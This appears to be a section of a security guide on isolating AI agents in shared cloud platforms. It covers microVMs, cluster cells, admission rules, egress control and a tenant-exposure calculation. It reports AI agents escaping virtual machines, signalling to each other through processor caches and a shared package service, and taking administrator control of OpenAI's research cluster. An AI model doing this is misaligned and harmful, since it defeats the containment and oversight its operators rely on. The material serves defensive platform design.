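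Virtual machines have also failed in tests. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026), of the security company Trail of Bits, reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model with strong hacking skills, escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times. Dinaburg updated the host's software after each of the first two escapes, but the model escaped the final version by finding flaws that nobody had reported.

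One researcher ran this test on one computer, using QEMU, general-purpose software that imitates much more hardware than a microVM needs. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) says Firecracker, which AWS uses for AgentCore, provided some containment but vulnerabilities remained. Dinaburg had to restart the host whenever the model's attempts froze it. On a shared machine, each freeze would have stopped every tenant's work, even when the escape failed.

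*Securing our frontier model training environment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's own hardened virtual machines. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of the agents combined several bugs to escape microVMs. OpenAI sent fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Docker's Moby project and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. Other platforms that use this software can benefit from the fixes only after installing them.

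MicroVMs are still the best of the three choices for running untrusted code, since an attacker normally needs to exploit more flaws to escape one, but the evidence for that ranking is mostly about design. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments and found that researchers almost never test competing isolation designs on the same benchmark. Nobody can therefore reliably quantify how much safer a platform becomes when it moves from containers to microVMs, and designers should plan for some escapes with either.

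### What separate microVMs still share

Two microVMs on one machine share a processor, and OpenAI's tests showed that agents could communicate through it. 凤凰网's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the agents had no network connection and no writable shared files. They exchanged test messages through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. One agent changed the state of the cache, and the other detected the change by timing its own reads.

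The agents also communicated through shared storage, competition for processor time and a shared store of security certificates. Most of the channels were slow and hard to use. In most tests, OpenAI told the agents which channel to try or how to encode the messages, but in one test the agents worked out a method from a broad list of weaknesses.

These channels need cooperating code on both sides, so they don't give a hostile tenant direct access to a neighbour's files. But they could help an attacker who controls two sandboxes on the same machine. For example, an injected instruction might take over the retailer's agent, whose sandbox has no internet access, while the attacker runs a second agent in an account with open internet access. The first agent could then pass the second a stolen password, which is short enough to send over even a slow channel.

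If each tenant has its own physical machine, tenants don't share a processor. OpenAI has instead added monitoring for these signals, which costs less but depends on recognising them.

### Dividing the platform above the sandbox

If each machine serves only one tenant, code that escapes a sandbox finds only that tenant's sandboxes on the host. It may still obtain the machine's identity, so this separation can fail if every machine's identity can read every tenant's data. A machine rented from a cloud provider is also usually a virtual machine on hardware shared with the provider's other customers, though providers also rent out whole physical machines at a higher price.

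Separate cloud accounts or projects add a boundary around permissions. An identity in one account normally can't use another account's storage or databases unless someone grants it access. The default service agent on Vertex AI crossed between projects, so a provider that creates separate projects still has to check which identities can do the same.

A provider can add another boundary by dividing its Kubernetes clusters into independent groups, often called *cells*. Each cell has its own control plane, job queue and databases, and serves a fixed set of customers. If Replicate had used a separate queue and password for each group of customers, the password that Wiz found on one machine would have exposed only one group's requests. Cells also let a provider try an update on a few customers before installing it everywhere.

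The cells are independent only if they have separate credentials, and Hugging Face's shared connector credential violated that condition. Each cluster should have its own signing keys, database passwords and administrator credentials, and should reject those from other clusters. An operator can test this by trying one cluster's credentials on the others and checking that every attempt fails.

Providers also need systems that work across the whole platform, such as those that create accounts, distribute software and send bills. These systems can reconnect the parts of the platform that the provider has separated. A deployment tool that can install software in every cell has the same reach as a shared administrator credential. The provider can limit this risk by giving the tool a different credential for each cell, making it update one cell at a time, and requiring a person's approval before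 it moves to the next.

### Rejecting privileged workloads

Inside a cluster, *admission rules* can stop dangerous pods from starting. For pods that run tenants' code, they should reject any request to:

- run as a privileged container, with nearly all the powers of the machine itself
- attach the host's files or devices
- share the host's network or see its other processes
- use a service identity other than the one the platform has assigned
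- start from an image outside the approved registry

Kubernetes includes a ready-made "restricted" policy that blocks most requests of the first three kinds. Rules for identities and images need further configuration.

Rules should list what a pod may do rather than everything dangerous. SAP's rules missed two dangerous settings, and lists of forbidden commands for coding agents have similar gaps. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 such lists, in which between 69% and 98.6% could be evaded, depending on the method. Those lists restricted commands rather than pods, but the people who wrote them also had to anticipate every harmful request.

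The rules also have to cover the platform's own components, such as the storage driver at Hugging Face, which an operator might easily exempt as trusted software. If a component needs special access to the machine, the operator can allow that access in a separate namespace and reject similar requests from anywhere else.

Admission rules have two limits. Anyone who can edit the rules can remove them, so the identities that run workloads should not have that permission. The rules also apply only to requests that go through the cluster's control plane, so code that already has root on a machine can bypass them by starting other programs there directly.

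### Keeping the control plane out of reach

A sandbox that runs an agent's scripts rarely needs to connect to the control plane. A trusted program on the host can collect the next job, start a sandbox, pass it the script and return the output. The operator can then block all network connections from the sandbox to the control plane.

If agents need to use some of the platform's services, those services should check every caller, which SAP's installer did not do. In Benkovich and Valkov's Agyn platform, agents' pods can contact platform services only over a separate encrypted network. Each agent's certificate identifies it before a service processes its request, and the network refuses any connection that the agent's policy does not allow. Agyn leaves the choice of sandbox to the operator. Benkovich and Valkov compare Agyn's features with those of other platforms but don't report an attack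 on it, so the design is promising and still unproven.

Even when a platform blocks sandboxes from reaching the control plane, the host machine must still communicate with it to receive work. Code that escapes onto the host can use that connection, so the host's identity should grant only the permissions needed for the work on that host.

An intruder with that identity can also obtain tokens for the node's pods, as happened with Hugging Face's storage driver. Components with broad permissions should therefore run on machines that never host tenants' code. A few components, such as parts of a storage driver, have to run on every machine. These should have only the permissions they need there, because an intruder with root on any machine can act as the components running on it.

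### One escape on a platform with 1,000 tenants

A simplified example with invented figures can show how much these divisions matter. Suppose a platform has 1,000 tenants in five clusters of 200, with 20 tenants on each machine, and hostile code has escaped onto one of the machines. The code has a 10% chance of gaining control of that machine's cluster. If it does, it has a 50% chance of finding a shared credential that gives it control of the other four.

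There are three possible outcomes. In 90% of cases, the code gets no further than the machine and exposes the 19 other tenants there. In 5% of cases (10% × 50%), it gains the cluster but goes no further, exposing 199 others. In the remaining 5%, it exposes all 999. The expected number of other tenants exposed is the average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances:

0.90 × 19 + 0.05 × 199 + 0.05 × 999 = 17.1 + 9.95 + 49.95 = 77.0

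If credentials work in only one cluster, the last outcome can't happen, and the code gets no further than the cluster in 10% of cases. If each tenant has its own machine, the code exposes no other tenant unless it gains control of the cluster.

| Design | Calculation | Expected other tenants exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared machines and a shared credential | 0.90 × 19 + 0.05 × 199 + 0.05 × 999 | 77.0 |
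| Cluster-scoped credentials only | 0.90 × 19 + 0.10 × 199 | 37.0 |
| One tenant per machine only | 0.90 × 0 + 0.05 × 199 + 0.05 × 999 | 59.9 |
| Both | 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 199 | 19.9 |

Changing the credentials helps more than separating the machines, because the rare takeover of every cluster accounts for almost two-thirds of the original expected number, 77.0. This ranking depends on the 10% chance of gaining control of the cluster. If the chance were 1%, cluster-scoped credentials would reduce the expected number only from 24.8 to 20.8, while one tenant per machine would reduce it to 6.0. The two measures are equally useful when the chance is about 4.5%. A provider with strict admission rules and node identities that have few permissions may gain more from separate machines than the table suggests.

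Cluster size matters much more once credentials are cluster-scoped. Using 20 clusters of 50 tenants would reduce the expected number from 77.0 to 69.5 with a shared credential, and from 37.0 to 22.0 with cluster-scoped credentials.

The calculation also assumes that separate machines do not change the chance of an attacker taking over the cluster, and it counts every exposed tenant equally. An attacker who wants one hospital's records may care little about how many other tenants are within reach. Individual incidents would also differ widely from the average. In the original design, 90% of escapes would expose 19 other tenants, but 5% would expose every tenant, which could put the provider out of business.

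Every figure in the table assumes that an escape has already happened. A stronger sandbox that halved the number of escapes would also halve the expected yearly exposure in all four designs, so it adds to the benefit of partition but doesn't replace it.

### Shared services in OpenAI's research cluster

The example leaves out supporting services, such as a package store or a logging system, which can connect sandboxes that are otherwise separate. In July 2026, such services connected sandboxes in the research cluster from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The cluster ran OpenAI's own training and evaluation work, and OpenAI reports no effect on customers' data. But the runs were supposed to be isolated from one another, as tenants are on a shared platform.

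Each run had its own container, but many runs used the same credential for Artifactory, an internal package service that OpenAI provided so agents could install software without direct internet access. In May, agents in separate runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, which the shared credential let them do without exploiting any flaw. In late June, agents used the same credential as a starting point to gain administrator rights over the service.

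OpenAI took the package service offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and removed the shared credential from new runs. The rebuilt service had another flaw, which agents used to reach the internet on 8 July. The next day, one agent gained root access on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent reached the internet through the package service instead.

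On 19 July, other agents escaped from one of the package service's containers by exploiting a publicly known kernel flaw. They took over the machine running it and then gained administrator rights over the cluster. This also gave them tokens for OpenAI's systems for storing secrets, managing identities and building software. On the same day, agents in a separate run found a key that earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used it to regain administrator rights there.

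Stronger sandboxes alone would not have prevented this, because the agents had permission to contact the package service. The Stack quotes the security executive Jason Keirstead, who argued that agents did not need access to a service that fetched packages for them. They could have asked for a package, and a person or another system could have placed it in a read-only location. This would have removed the route to the internet and the place for leaving notes. Agents would have to wait whenever they needed an unexpected package, although a platform can reduce these delays by stocking common packages in advance.

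Separate credentials would have helped less than Keirstead's proposal. They would have made it easier to trace each run and revoke its access, but all the runs would still have depended on one exploitable service.

### The rebuilt cluster

OpenAI designed the new cluster on the assumption that an intruder may take over any workload, supporting service or machine.

| Part | Before the incident | Rebuilt design |
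|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A container for each run | A virtual machine for high-risk or untrusted code |
| Package service | Shared by many runs, often with one credential | Removed from the research sandboxes |
| Other supporting services | Some runs could reach shared services | Isolated, restricted or replaced |
| Network | Rules that varied between workloads | Separate controls around the sandbox and around the cluster, which workloads should not be able to change |
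| Web access | Some runs could reach live websites through a controlled service | A cached copy of the web for frontier training |

The two layers of network control are the most useful part for other platforms to copy. If code escapes from a sandbox and disables the rules around it, the rules around the cluster should still apply. The cluster rules have to be in systems that the escaped code cannot administer, or one stolen credential could disable both layers.

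OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) extends the stronger sandboxes to software that processes models' output, since hostile output could take over that software too. Hugging Face's experience with its dataset workers shows that agent platforms need the same precaution for programs that read agents' files or format their results.

OpenAI also aimed to ensure that no single compromise could give access to the internet or another internal network. It had not achieved this everywhere by 20 September, when a model in training got online through a badly configured DNS server, according to Constantin. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days and ended live internet access for all such training.

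Afterwards, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new environment, using hundreds of billions of tokens. The agents' escapes from microVMs happened during this test. OpenAI said the models found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to discover flaws it does not know about. This was a much harder test than most platforms attempt, although OpenAI both designed the environment and judged the result.

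Since the incident, the company has also prepared for failures by adding decoys, sensors on the host machines and tools for stopping groups of workloads. By November, a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A shared platform needs a similar switch for each tenant, machine and cluster, so that operators can stop an attack without shutting down the whole service.

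### Egress control

A platform should block all network traffic from a sandbox by default and allow only the destinations that the agent's task requires. It should enforce these rules outside the sandbox, where the agent's code cannot change them. The rules also have to cover internal addresses, including those of other sandboxes, the metadata service and the control plane. Otherwise, code in a sandbox with no internet access may still be able to attack other sandboxes.

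Name lookups need their own restrictions, as both AgentCore and OpenAI's September incident showed. A platform can provide a name server that answers only for approved destinations, or turn lookups off for agents that need no outside names.

Code in a sandbox that allows connections only to approved servers can still send data elsewhere through one of those servers. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, October 2026) reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that let code send data to an attacker's server this way. The researchers knew of no attacks that used it, but Vercel had no patch at the time.

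Approving a destination is safer when the platform also limits what the agent can do there. An agent that only needs to download software packages should not be able to upload files. Limits on the amount of data leaving a sandbox can catch the theft of a large database but will probably miss the theft of a password, so they work best alongside a credential proxy.

OpenAI's cached web goes further, because the agent never contacts a live website. It suits training, where last month's page is usually good enough. The retailer's agent may need to check a supplier's current price or place an order, which it cannot do with a cached copy. OpenAI's isolation is not complete either, because staff still need some outside connections to run and watch the tests.

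An agent platform can instead set rules for each task. The retailer's sales analysis can run with no internet access, while a separate agent that checks suppliers' prices can reach their sites but not the sales files. An injected instruction on a supplier's site would then reach an agent with little worth stealing. This takes more work to set up than one general-purpose agent, and the two agents must not share a workspace that would let the price checker influence the sales agent.

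### What dedicated infrastructure costs

The platform in the example needs 50 machines when 20 tenants share each one, and 1,000 when each tenant has its own. If the machines were the same size, the provider would pay for 20 times as many, and most would be idle much of the time. For this reason, Benkovich and Valkov consider it impractical to reserve machines for every agent in advance, and they designed Agyn to use computing power only while an agent is running.

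Smaller machines reduce the cost. The provider could replace each large machine with four machines a quarter of its size, each holding five tenants. The total computing power would stay the same, but each machine would need its own operating system and monitoring. With cluster-scoped credentials, the expected number of other tenants exposed would fall from 37.0 to 23.5. That reduction is nearly four-fifths of what the provider would get by giving every tenant its own machine.

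A provider can also assign a machine to one tenant while that tenant is active, then wipe it before assigning it to another. The provider would need enough machines for the busiest hour instead of one for every tenant. The first request after a quiet period would be slower, and the provider would have to make sure nothing from the previous tenant remained, including any software an intruder had hidden.

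Partitioning also takes staff time. OpenAI said in August that the new standards for its research environments had caused "great cost and delays", and many workloads were still waiting to move to them. Monitoring added computing equal to about 20% of the model use being monitored. OpenAI was rebuilding its systems in a hurry after an intrusion, while developing models with unusual hacking ability. A platform that separates its clusters from the start should spend less, but OpenAI does not give enough detail to estimate how much less.

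OpenAI reserved its strictest safeguards for its most capable models and for cybersecurity work. A shared platform can similarly isolate some tenants more strictly than others. A health care company with confidential records has good reason to pay for dedicated machines. A free trial account holds little that needs protecting, but anyone can open one to run hostile code, so trial accounts should never share a machine with the health care company.

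In the example, changing the credentials prevents more exposure than buying 950 machines and requires mostly engineering work. Most providers should therefore start with separate credentials, admission rules and limited node identities, then offer dedicated machines to the tenants who need them. A customer considering dedicated machines should ask whether the control plane, job queue and administrator credentials are also separate. If they are not, an intruder who starts on another tenant's machine could still reach the customer's data.
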